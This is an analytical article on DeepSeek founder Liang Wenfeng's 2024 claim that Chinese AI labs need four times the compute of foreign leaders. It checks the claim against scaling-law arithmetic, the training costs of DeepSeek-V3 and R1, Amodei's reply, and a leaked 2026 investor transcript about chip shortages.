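# Liang Wenfeng's claim that Chinese AI labs need four times the compute

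## July 2024: what Liang said and whether two doublings make four

Liang Wenfeng is the founder of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that develops large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In July 2024 he estimated that the best Chinese AI laboratories had to use about four times as much computation as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He reached this figure by combining two doublings, one for weaker model design and training and one for weaker use of data. He gave the estimate in a few sentences of a long interview, mostly about innovation and hiring, half a year before the models DeepSeek-V3 and R1 made his company famous outside China.

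Liang studied at Zhejiang University and in 2015 co-founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by algorithm. Ma writes in *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek* (2025) that Liang began buying Nvidia's AI chips by the thousand in 2021, and that acquaintances took this for a quirky hobby. By mid-2022 High-Flyer owned more than 10,000 A100s, then the most advanced AI chip on the market. Only four other companies in China had that many, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. High-Flyer launched DeepSeek in 2023 and paid for it alone. The declared goal was artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human intelligence.

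### The interview

The interview appeared on 17 July 2024 in Waves (暗涌), a publication of the business-news company 36Kr. Its reporter Yu Lili had profiled Liang in *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023). A price war had made him newsworthy again. In May 2024 DeepSeek had released DeepSeek-V2, an open-weight model (anyone can download its trained parameters). DeepSeek charged 1 yuan per million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, which was about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The Chinese start-up Zhipu cut one of its prices within five days, and ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed.

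Two design changes made V2 cheap. A language model keeps a record of every earlier token while it writes, which takes up a lot of memory. V2's "multi-head latent attention" stores a compressed version of this record and rebuilds the details when it needs them, as *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes. This cut memory use to between 5 and 13% of the usual amount. V2 is also a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small network selects a few specialised blocks for each token, so the model uses only some of its parameters at a time. The attention design mainly saves money when a model runs. A mixture of experts also reduces the calculation needed for training, which was the subject of Liang's estimate.

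The interviewer asked why DeepSeek worked on model structure when most Chinese companies copied Llama, the open-weight model family of the American company Meta. Liang answered that Llama's design was a reasonable choice for shipping applications quickly, but that it was already an estimated two generations behind the foreign state of the art in training efficiency and running cost. When the interviewer asked where that gap came from, Liang gave the fourfold estimate.

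Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Model structure is the design of the network, such as its form of attention or its use of experts. Training dynamics are how learning proceeds during a run, including whether the run stays stable and how fast the error falls. Data efficiency is how much a model learns from a given amount of text. Liang was estimating an efficiency gap, which is how many times more compute one lab needs than another to reach the same result at the same date.

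### What the Chinese says

Liang said there was 一倍的差距, literally a gap of "one times", in structure and training dynamics, which he explained as needing 两倍的算力, twice the compute, for the same effect. He described a gap of the same size in data efficiency, saying the labs needed twice the training data and twice the compute. Combined, he said, the two gaps meant 多消耗4倍算力, literally "consuming 4 times more compute".

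That last phrase is loose. Taken strictly, 多消耗4倍 means consuming four times *extra*, or five times in all, as "four times more" does in English. Liang meant four times as much, since his two doublings give four and nothing in the passage would give five. The English versions are also loose. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an annotated translation, has "four times more computing power needed". Cosmia Nebula's translation of Yu also blurs the comparison by referring to the best "domestic or foreign level", while the Chinese text in 暗涌 plainly compares the best domestic level with the best foreign one.

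Liang hedged more than later retellings of a "fourfold gap" suggest. He opened with "we estimate" (我们估计) and attached "might" (可能) to each of the two doublings. He named no models, cited no experiment and published nothing to back the numbers. DeepSeek knew how much compute its own training runs used, but the leading American labs did not publish their methods, so it is hard to see how he could have measured the difference. The two round factors of two are probably an experienced engineer's impression of the gap.

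Llama makes it harder to treat the gap as one between countries. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that many Chinese labs first built on Llama and its architecture, so Liang was placing an American design on the weak side of the gap. Part of what he described must therefore have been the difference between published and unpublished methods, which an American company that copied Llama would have faced too. According to CSIS, US firms had already discovered some of the techniques DeepSeek later published, but had kept quiet about them. Still, Liang was comparing China's best with the world's best, and China's best in July 2024 presumably included V2, which had moved away from the Llama design. He did not say how much of the gap came from secrecy rather than skill.

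### The arithmetic

Whether two doublings make four can be checked with a standard formula. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the source of what the field calls the Chinchilla scaling law, models the result of a training run as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers fitted to their experiments. Training compute is approximately

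C = 6ND

because each parameter takes part in about six operations per token.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, supply the missing piece with their notion of "effective data". If one lab's training extracts half as much from each token as another's, its D tokens count as only D/2, and its loss is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D/2)^β

To cancel the handicap, the lab trains the same model on 2D tokens, which raises its compute to 6N(2D), or 2C. That is twice the data and twice the compute, as Liang said.

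Conversely, a lab that keeps its compute budget at C gets the loss that the leader would get from 6N(D/2), or C/2. Changing the balance between model size and data doesn't help, because every combination (N, D) that the lab can train with C gives the same loss as a combination (N, D/2) that the leader can train with C/2. The lowest loss each can reach is therefore also the same, so the lab needs exactly twice the leader's compute to match it, whatever the values of the constants α and β.

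If the structural weakness also makes each parameter half as effective, N counts as N/2 and effective compute becomes 6(N/2)(D/2), or C/4. Treating the structural gap as a factor of two on compute, as Liang did, gives the same result.

If the leader trains a model of 100 billion parameters on 1.67 trillion tokens, it uses 10^24 FLOP. The weaker lab needs 3.33 trillion tokens to make up for its data, which doubles the compute to 2×10^24 FLOP, and 200 billion parameters to make up for its structure, which doubles it again to 4×10^24. With the constants of the 2022 fit (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28), the leader reaches a loss of about 1.92. The weaker lab reaches about 1.97 if it uses only 10^24 FLOP, with the leader's model size and token count. It therefore needs four times the compute to close a gap of about 0.05 in the loss.

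A fourfold gap is at least plausible. Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods halved the compute needed for a given result about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, two halvings take about sixteen months. Liang mentioned in the interview the common view that China was one or two years behind, which fits that figure. The agreement is weak evidence because the rate is so uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a tenfold gain per year, with a range from 2 to 50. At tenfold a year, a fourfold gap amounts to about seven months.

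### Where the multiplication can fail

The derivation assumes that the two weaknesses are separate, but Liang's categories overlap. For example, a lab might have a poorly tuned optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, so its models learn half as much from every token. This is a fault in training dynamics and also, by definition, poor data efficiency. Anyone who counts it under both headings gets a compute multiplier of four when the true one is two. Changes to structure can also affect data efficiency. According to Tramel (2026), in *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, the data needs of a mixture-of-experts model grow with its total parameters and not just the active ones, so a lab that improves its structure by adopting this design may look worse on data.

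Even distinct improvements tend to yield a smaller gain together than their separate gains multiplied. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a small modern Transformer (the network design behind nearly all current language models) and undid four later refinements. The gains measured one at a time multiplied to 3.55, but undoing all four together showed a gain of only 1.33. For the longer step from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the modern Transformer, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T did, so swapping one part at a time exaggerates what each part contributes.

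In September 2026, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reported a test closer to Liang's split. The experimenters trained small models on combinations of model recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better recipes alone were worth 1.24 times the compute each year, and better data alone 1.51 times. Together they were worth 1.57 times, less than the product of 1.87. If Liang's two doublings overlapped in the same proportion, the total would be about 2.7, though that figure is only an illustration. The experimenters consider the two kinds of gain mostly independent, since adding a recipe effect and a data effect explains 88% of the variation in their test scores. Their largest runs also used only 10^19 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the example above.

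A shortage of data would push the multiple above four. The derivation assumes the weaker lab can double its tokens, but good text is finite. If the lab in the example had only its 1.67 trillion tokens, it would have to compensate with a bigger model. With the 2022 constants, it would need about 5.8 times as many parameters, so the data weakness alone would require 5.8 times the compute instead of twice. Including the structural factor brings the total to nearly twelve times.

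A lab can reduce this problem by training on the same text again, though each pass takes as much compute as the first and the model learns less from repeated text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) accounts for this by adding a repetition penalty to the formula. One extra pass is enough for a doubling, and according to Tramel, serious trouble starts after about two passes and is worst for mixture-of-experts models. So a twofold gap is probably manageable, unless the lab was already repeating its text.

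The compute gap between a better and a worse method can change with scale, so a single figure such as "four times" may not hold for both small and large runs. Gundlach and colleagues replace the fixed multiplier with a function f(C): the better method needs only C/f(C) to match what the worse method does with C. For some improvements f hardly changes. For others it grows. In their experiments, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose from 7.9 times to 29 times as the target performance increased. The compute wasted by mistakes in the training recipe can also grow with scale. Labs once followed an earlier scaling rule that made models too large for their data. By the paper's formula, they used about 1.8 times as much compute as necessary at 10^21 FLOP and 3.7 times as much at 1.3×10^22.

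*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the extreme case with a toy model in which capability equals compute times the quality of the algorithms, except that quality above the level of compute has no effect. If the leader's algorithms have quality 4 and the follower's have quality 1, the two perform equally with one unit of compute each. To match the leader's performance with two units, the follower needs four, a twofold gap. To match its performance with four, the follower needs sixteen, a fourfold gap. The follower's algorithms are the same throughout, and it looks further behind only because the runs are larger.

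This probably doesn't invalidate Liang's estimate. Chinese and American labs in 2024 were all training Transformers, and when Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern Transformer with one stripped of its post-2017 refinements, the two improved with compute at almost the same rate (exponents of 0.093 and 0.089). The gap between two such models stays roughly constant as compute grows. But their models had at most 29 million parameters, and they ran no experiments of their own on data quality, where Liang thought Chinese labs were weak, or on mixtures of experts, where DeepSeek was doing its most original work. A fourfold gap in mid-2024 could have been twofold at small scale and sixfold at the largest.

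### Needing more compute and having less

When the interview later turned to fundraising, Liang said, in ChinaTalk's translation, "Money has never been the problem for us." The problem, he said, was the ban on shipping advanced chips to China. He meant the US export controls, which had been in force since October 2022. A year after they took effect, the US tightened them to cover the slowed-down chips Nvidia had designed for Chinese buyers.

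A compute shortage is a different complaint from the fourfold estimate, though people often confuse the two. The shortage is how many times less compute one lab has than another, and the efficiency gap is how many times more it would need for the same result. Liang gave a number only for the efficiency gap. Even if DeepSeek had been able to buy every chip it wanted, it would still have needed four times the leader's compute for each result, though it would have had enough.

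A lab's compute gap and efficiency gap multiply to limit how good its best model can be. If a lab has a fifth of the leader's compute (an invented figure) and needs four times as much compute to get the same result, its largest possible run would match a run by the leader on a twentieth of the leader's compute. Lifting the export controls would change the compute gap, and better research would change the efficiency gap.

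In practice each affects the other. Liang had told Yu in 2023 that research takes many more experiments and comparisons than copying, and so needs more computing power. A lab short of chips therefore finds improvements more slowly, and if the best ones only show a benefit in large runs, it may not find them at all. But scarcity also gave DeepSeek a reason to use less compute, and WIRED's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* credits the chip controls with pushing the company towards more efficient training methods. A shortage can widen the efficiency gap or help to close it. In July 2024 Liang did not say which he expected, only that DeepSeek's job was to keep narrowing the gaps. When he spoke to investors in May 2026, he talked about chips.

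## December 2024 to 2025: the claim after DeepSeek-V3 and R1

In December 2024, five months after the interview, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which seemed to contradict Liang's claim that Chinese labs need four times the compute. The model scored close to the best American models on many tests and had a reported training cost of under $6 million. In January 2025 DeepSeek followed it with R1, which adds step-by-step reasoning to V3, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%.

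### V3's training run

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800s, the version of the H100 chip that Nvidia designed for China under the first export controls. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.576 million. The figure covers only the final run and excludes salaries, data and earlier experiments, which usually use more compute than the final run. Epoch AI found that final runs used less than half of research compute at all three companies it examined, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

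V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula C = 6ND gives the compute. For a mixture of experts, N counts only the active parameters, the convention that *UberWeb* (2026) follows:

C = 6 × (37×10^9) × (14.8×10^12) ≈ 3.3×10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3 is usually compared with Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which is dense, meaning it uses every parameter for every token. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) puts that model's training compute at 3.8×10^25 FLOP, about 11.5 times DeepSeek-V3's.

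| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Release | December 2024 | July 2024 |
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 405 billion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| Training compute | 3.3×10^24 FLOP | 3.8×10^25 FLOP |
| Chip-hours | 2.79 million | 30.84 million |
| Score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science | 59.1% | 51.1% |

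The ratio of chip-hours is nearly the same, about 11. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy pointed this out when V3 appeared, in a comment that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. Dividing compute by chip-hours gives about 330 trillion operations per second for each of DeepSeek's chips and 340 trillion for each of Meta's. DeepSeek therefore saved almost entirely by doing less calculation. The division also shows that DeepSeek's reported figures are consistent with each other. Some critics suspected DeepSeek of understating the cost, but Epoch AI considered that implausible.

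Most of the saving came from the mixture of experts, since V3 uses under 6% of its parameters on any one token. This design is hard to train because the network that assigns tokens to experts tends to overload a few of them while the rest learn little. Engineers usually correct this with a training penalty that interferes with learning, but V3 balances the load without relying on one. V3 also learns to predict more than one upcoming token at each position, so it learns more from the same text. Storing many numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 allows a chip to do up to twice as many operations per second, which lowers the cost of training without changing the FLOP count. DeepSeek's chips were no faster than Meta's in practice, so the overhead of a mixture of experts, such as moving data between chips, probably offset this gain.

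These techniques address the first of the two weaknesses Liang identified, model structure and training dynamics. DeepSeek reported that the run had no unrecoverable jumps in the error and never had to go back to an earlier checkpoint. Meta's team had chosen a dense design over a mixture of experts because they wanted a stable run.

The second weakness, data efficiency, is harder to judge. V3 and Llama trained on almost the same number of tokens, so DeepSeek's savings came from the model, not the data. DeepSeek took its text only from web pages and e-books, but *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that some pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from those models indirectly. This would be accidental distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. To the extent that it helped, V3's data efficiency depended partly on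 compute that OpenAI had paid for.

### Why Llama is the wrong yardstick

Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* calls V3 extremely good for its compute compared with its peers. But Liang's estimate was about the best foreign labs, and he had excluded Llama from that group by putting it two generations behind. Meta's test scores alone don't show such a gap. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, OpenAI's GPT-4o beat the largest Llama on only 7 of 16 tests, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat it on only 6 of 15. But Liang was talking about efficiency, and the scores don't measure how much compute each model took. The paper does say that Llama 3's design had barely changed since the first two generations and that the gains came mainly from better data and larger scale, which fits his view of Llama's structure.

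V3 scored higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a set of competition-style maths problems (90.2% to 78.3%), but lower on GPQA (59.1% to 65.0%) and on a test of fixing bugs in real software (42.0% to 50.8%). Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI published the training compute of these models, so outsiders could not calculate the ratio in Liang's claim. People often use Llama's figures for comparison because Meta published them. Those figures show that by the end of 2024 DeepSeek was far more efficient than Meta, an American company whose model design many Chinese labs had copied.

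### What R1 added

R1 started from V3's base model and went through a second stage of training, reinforcement learning. DeepSeek first built a trial version, R1-Zero, with this method alone. For each maths or coding problem the model wrote 16 answers, and a program checked which were right. Each answer then received a score relative to its group:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

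If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the right ones. Comparing answers within a group removes the need for a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to judge them. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, R1-Zero rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The finished R1 reached 79.8%, against 79.2% for OpenAI's reasoning model o1. On GPQA, o1 scored 75.7% and R1 scored 71.5%.

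A later version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this stage took 147,000 H800 hours, or $294,000 at the same $2 an hour. R1-Zero took 101,000 of those hours. The total excludes trial runs on a smaller model and adds about 5% to V3's cost.

R1 provides little evidence about a fourfold gap because the second stage of training cost so little. If OpenAI could have done the same reinforcement learning with a quarter of the compute, the combined cost of V3 and R1 would have fallen by less than 4%. Prices are also weak evidence because they depend partly on each company's profit margin. DeepSeek sold R1's output at 4% of o1's price, according to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025).

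### Amodei's reply and the correction for date

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied at the end of January 2025 in the essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He thought V3 was the real achievement and R1 mostly a replication of o1, but he denied that V3's cost was unusual. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given result falls about fourfold each year. He also considered V3 worse than the American models, by an assumed factor of two in compute. Multiplying the two, he concluded that V3 would be "on trend" if it cost about an eighth as much as American models developed a year before.

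Amodei's fourfold yearly rate agrees with two trends that RAND cites. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues also estimated, which is a gain of 2.8 times a year. Chips double their performance per dollar every two years, or 1.4 times a year, and multiplying the two gains gives about 4. Amodei describes progress in methods as a stream of "compute multipliers", with frequent small ones of about 1.2, some medium ones of about 2 and an occasional one of about 10. Two medium ones multiplied together equal Liang's fourfold gap.

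The argument works for any two labs whose models date from different times. Suppose the follower's run costs C and an older run by the leader cost R times as much. If the leader had settled for the follower's weaker result, it would have paid q times less, or RC/q. The cost of that result falls by a factor of r each year, so t years later the leader would pay RC/(q·r^t). The efficiency gap G is the follower's cost divided by this amount:

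G = q·r^t / R

With Amodei's numbers, q = 2 and r^t = 4, so a model that is eight times cheaper (R = 8) gives G = 1, or no gap. A fourfold gap would give R = 2, so a lab with the gap Liang claimed could still have made a slightly weaker model for half of what the Americans had paid a year earlier. To refute Liang, V3 has to be cheaper than older American models by much more than a factor of two.

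The gap was probably smaller than fourfold when V3 came out. Amodei wrote that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, seven to ten months before V3, cost "a few $10M's". If that means $30 million, the cost ratio R is 5.4. If costs fall fourfold a year, they fall by a factor of 2.7 in eight and a half months, so the gap is G = 2 × 2.7 / 5.4, or almost exactly 1. The gap is 1.5 if Sonnet cost $20 million and 0.6 if it cost $50 million, which would make DeepSeek the more efficient lab. Amodei set out to play V3 down, but his numbers leave hardly any room for a fourfold gap. He came close to saying so when he wrote that, for the first time, the company to demonstrate the expected cost reduction was Chinese.

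The result depends heavily on how fast costs fall. With $30 million for Sonnet and the factor of two for quality unchanged, Epoch AI's range of yearly rates gives these gaps:

| Yearly fall in the cost of a given result | Implied efficiency gap |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.6 |
| 4 times (Amodei) | 1.0 |
| 10 times (Epoch AI's best guess) | 1.9 |
| 50 times | 5.9 |

For the gap to be fourfold, costs would have to fall nearly thirtyfold a year. The same correction makes little difference to the Llama comparison. Llama 3.1 and V3 came out five months apart, and at an improvement of 2.8 times a year, better methods account for a factor of only 1.5. That leaves a factor of more than seven from the 11.5-fold difference in compute.

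Amodei had an interest in the outcome. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and he wrote that the main goal of his essay was to defend export controls, which he had called for a few weeks earlier. He gave no exact cost for Sonnet, and all three of his factors are rough guesses. In a 2020 paper, his team had estimated the yearly gain from better methods at 1.68 times. He also assumed a full year of progress in the eightfold figure, though by his own dates the models were less than a year apart. When he repeated the argument in an interview with ChinaTalk, he compared V3 with models trained "half a year to a year ago". Over half a year, the fourfold yearly trend accounts for only a factor of two.

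The trend itself is in dispute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post of February 2026, notes that Amodei's guess is close to two other estimates, but its author doubts that training efficiency has improved exponentially at all. The post attributes perhaps a tenfold gain since 2018 to improvements in the learning algorithm, excluding the Transformer itself. If costs fall more slowly than Amodei assumed, V3 was ahead of the trend and DeepSeek's gap was smaller still.

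Other objections point the opposite way. Amodei called his factor of two for quality "quite generous" to V3, and with a factor of eight the gap would again be fourfold. No single factor can describe a model that was much better than Sonnet at mathematics and much worse at software. He also accepted DeepSeek's account of how it trained V3, setting aside the reports of distillation, and noted that outsiders can check the model's size but not the number of tokens it trained on.

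A more serious problem is that the correction compares DeepSeek with an estimate of the leader's position based on a trend, and outsiders couldn't see where the leader actually was. If Anthropic or OpenAI had secretly found methods in 2024 that put them well ahead of the trend, a large gap could have remained after V3. The calculation still makes a fourfold gap at the end of 2024 unlikely, at least for DeepSeek. It doesn't apply to the other Chinese labs, which Liang's estimate also covered.

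### "A 4x compute disadvantage"

In the same week, Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang, two AI policy analysts, cited Liang's estimate in an essay on export controls. They wrote that the US-China compute gap, which the controls had widened, was still DeepSeek's main constraint. As evidence, they quoted the passage about needing four times the compute and said that DeepSeek's leadership had "openly acknowledged a 4x compute disadvantage despite their efficiency gains".

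The quotation starts at "this means we need twice the computing power", so it leaves out that "this" was a weakness in model structure and training dynamics. It then continues directly to Liang's later remark about the chip embargo. Together, the two passages suggest that the embargo had caused the fourfold gap, but Liang was describing a gap in efficiency and had given no number for a compute shortage.

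Heim and Huang's phrase can be defended, because needing more compute is a disadvantage, and it hurts most when chips are scarce. A lab with plenty of chips can make up for poor efficiency by using more of them. But a lab that is both less efficient and short of chips has to make up for both gaps, so four times as many chips would not have brought DeepSeek level with its competitors.

Estimates of DeepSeek's actual chip shortage in January 2025, which is separate from Liang's fourfold figure, varied widely. Amodei cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation and guessed that the major American companies had two or three times as many. If DeepSeek also had a fourfold efficiency gap to make up, it would have needed eight to twelve times its chips to match them. Chinese specialists who met on 26 January thought that DeepSeek had far fewer chips, about 10,000 older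 A100s and perhaps 3,000 H800s. An A100 does roughly a third of the work of an H800, so if both their count and Amodei's guess about the American companies were right, those companies had about twenty times DeepSeek's computing power.

The estimate was also out of date. The phrase "despite their efficiency gains" implies that the gap remained after V3, but Liang gave the estimate five months before V3 came out. Heim was more careful a week or so later. *DeepSeek's Lesson*, which he wrote with Ashley Lin for RAND, quotes Liang only on the chip embargo, omits the fourfold figure and says that the American advantage in algorithms "has weakened for now".

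DeepSeek is unlikely, though, to have closed a fourfold gap between July and December. The leaders' methods were becoming more efficient too, by about 1.5 times in five months at the rate RAND cites, so DeepSeek's would have had to become six times as efficient. The gap was more likely smaller than fourfold to begin with, at least for DeepSeek, whose V2 model already had V3's basic design.

Heim and Huang made a better case for a link between the two gaps, arguing that DeepSeek may have needed many chips to learn how to use few. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, gives some reason to doubt that this matters much. He catalogued 36 innovations used in training Llama 3 and V3, estimated how much compute each took to develop, and concluded that limits on compute alone would probably not slow such progress dramatically. But among the innovations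 that took significant compute, the amount needed doubled every year, so a shortage may hold back later discoveries more than it held back V3.

### Pioneers and followers

The meeting of 26 January was a closed-door session in China with dozens of AI researchers, investors and engineers. Geopolitechs' *An Informative Closed-Door Discussion on DeepSeek* summarises it in English without attributing views to individuals. The participants held that AI advances in steps, and that a follower needs about a tenth of the pioneer's compute to reach a step the pioneer has already reached. Pioneers have to train many models to find out what works, and most of that spending is not publicly visible.

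Liang had said that Chinese labs needed four times the compute, while these specialists said that followers needed only a tenth as much as pioneers. Both can be right, because Liang was comparing what each lab needs for the same result at the same date, and the specialists were comparing a pioneer's whole search with a later, better-informed attempt. For example, if a pioneer uses nine units of compute on experiments and one on its final run, a follower that needs four units for the run still uses less than half as much in total, as long as another lab is ahead and the follower can skip the experiments.

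The participants thought R1 was an easy case of following, because reasoning in mathematics and code is easy to check and the model's design had hardly changed. They also suggested that careful data labelling, which Liang reportedly took part in himself, might explain some of DeepSeek's efficiency. If so, DeepSeek had also been working on the second of the two weaknesses he had identified. They thought chips still mattered despite this efficiency, and said DeepSeek might achieve more with 100,000 or 200,000 of them.

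Their tenfold figure, like Liang's fourfold one, was an impression, and the evidence since then is limited. If followers need fewer experiments, their final runs should take a larger share of their research compute. Epoch AI checked this using the spending that MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed in January 2026 as they prepared to list their shares. MiniMax's share was higher, as expected, but Z.ai's was not.

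## May 2026: Liang describes the gap as a shortage of chips

On 20 May 2026 Liang spent almost four hours online with the investors in DeepSeek's first outside funding round. He told them China was behind the United States for one reason, a shortage of computing resources. He did not repeat the fourfold estimate. The number four came up again, but it referred to chips. The round raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), according to 华尔街见闻's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*, and 20 billion of that was Liang's own money. The meeting was private, but a transcript leaked two months later.

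### How far to trust the transcript

The business site Huxiu (虎嗅) published the text as *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026), with an opening warning that names and numbers could be wrong because software had transcribed the recording and an AI had edited the transcript without marking who was speaking. Huxiu's editors had not heard the recording, and neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the text.

The meeting itself almost certainly took place. 李 and 温 (2026), in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, reported for the newspaper National Business Daily that an institutional investor in DeepSeek had vouched for the content. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, wrote that Bloomberg had not verified the transcript. But their sources said DeepSeek had suspended its next funding round, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments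 to investors.

The wording is less reliable. One investor asks about catching up with "MILES" and reaching "Office" and "MIS" level. These are probably garbled references to Opus and Mythos, two of Anthropic's models, but The Low Down's English translation, *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* (2026), explains MILES as DeepSeek's own training software. A company's name has also evidently dropped out of a remark about efficiency. In the full text on the financial site Gelonghui, Liang calls the three leading American labs formidable, then says that "among these three" efficiency is highest and that "it" has burned the least money. The edited extracts by 李 and 温 turn this into a claim that all three are the most efficient.

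Figures that recur or fit together are more reliable than single ones. The ratio of four to one is unlikely to be a transcription error, because Liang equated 16,000 Huawei chips with 4,000 from Nvidia and elsewhere 200,000 with 50,000. The sizes he gave for DeepSeek's next models are less certain, and were transcribed as 150, "156" and "255" billion parameters. The host also asked everyone not to pass on numbers, especially chip counts, which suggests that the organisers believed the figures were real.

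Even if the transcript is accurate, Liang's remarks were something of a sales pitch. He planned to spend as much of the investors' money as possible on chips, so he had a reason to present chips as the main thing DeepSeek lacked.

### One cause for every difference

Liang said DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 "H" chips, presumably Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H800s that trained V3. Most had arrived in the previous month or two, so DeepSeek must have had fewer than 10,000 before that. That earlier total is far below the 50,000 Hopper chips that Amodei cited in January 2025, unless many of those were slower versions. It is much closer to the count by the Chinese specialists who met that month, which was 10,000 A100s and 3,000 H800s, together equivalent to about 6,300 H800s.

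DeepSeek had more chips on order, nearly all from Nvidia. Liang would have been glad to spend the whole 50 billion yuan within six months, but he thought spending 20 billion in a year would be a great success for his buyers because so few chips were for sale at a reasonable price. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* highlights a remark that DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". If the transcript is accurate, export controls limited the company's supply but didn't cut it off. Liang also blamed lower investment in China and the large number of Chinese labs that had to share the available chips. He said America had perhaps three companies building such models.

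To illustrate the shortage, he said that the largest American models used about 800 billion active parameters for each token, while Chinese ones were still in the tens of billions. The American figure is Liang's estimate, because the leading US labs do not publish the sizes of their models. On the same number of tokens, a model with 800 billion active parameters takes sixteen times as much training compute as one with 50 billion. Liang thought that the training run alone for the larger model would need 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and that DeepSeek could not afford this even if it spent everything it had raised.

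That chip count is plausible. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, an analysis for the newsletter Tech Buzz China, Cunningham (2026) estimates that 50,000 GB300s could in theory train Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in about five days. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so training a model with 800 billion on the same amount of text would take about 38 days. Liang's description of China was out of date by the end of July, when the largest Chinese models, such as K3, had 100 billion or more active parameters.

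Liang attributed even the difference in talent to compute. He thought roughly half of China's best researchers stayed in China and that the two countries drew on the same pool of people. But researchers learn by running experiments, and those in China could run fewer. He concluded that every visible difference, in people, models or applications, was caused by compute.

Liang's explanation is too simple. He said China's big internet companies were each getting more than 100,000 of Huawei's newest chips, while DeepSeek was getting 16,000. Yet he also said Alibaba and Tencent spent several times as much as DeepSeek to run a model, because they lacked DeepSeek's optimisations. If so, having more chips had not made them more efficient. A shortage of chips can explain why a lab trains smaller models and tests fewer ideas, but how well it uses its chips also depends on what it chooses to work on.

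### A twentieth of the compute

Liang's best-known line from the meeting came in his answer to an investor who asked whether today's chips would soon be obsolete. Liang said China was behind in computing power and had to accept smaller and weaker models, but that being behind also gave it time to find clever methods. He first put the lag at 12 months, then at 12 to 18 months, then at 6 to 12. "Simply put", he said, China was two years behind and did the work with a twentieth of America's compute. In the next sentence he changed the lag to one to two years but kept the figure of a twentieth.

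News reports chose different figures from the lags Liang mentioned. *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (凤凰网科技, 2026) gives 12 to 18 months, and *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) gives six to 18. Liang was thinking aloud, and the range of six months to two years is probably as precise as he meant to be. He was more consistent about the figure of one-twentieth, which he gave twice, but he did not say whether it referred to one training run, one lab's chips or the whole country's chips.

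Liang's figure of one-twentieth describes a result that China reaches later, when better methods have reduced the compute everyone needs for it, so it doesn't measure an efficiency gap. Whether Chinese labs were more or less efficient than American ones depends on how far the compute needed fell in between. Liang aimed to shorten the lag to six or even three months while still using only a fraction of America's compute. He thought China might overtake America in a few chosen areas, but not in every area while it had an order of magnitude less compute.

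### Model structure and training

In 2024, Liang attributed one of his two doublings to weaknesses in model structure and training dynamics. He did not mention these weaknesses in the transcript. He said that DeepSeek's designs kept getting more efficient, that its researchers knew of further ways to improve them, and that a more efficient design let the company train a larger model on the same compute.

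One investor told Liang that Chinese models were certainly more efficient than American ones. Liang replied more cautiously that China's costs "should" be lower. He named cost and product quality as the two areas where China had something of a structural advantage. He said American labs had not developed the ability to save because they did not need to.

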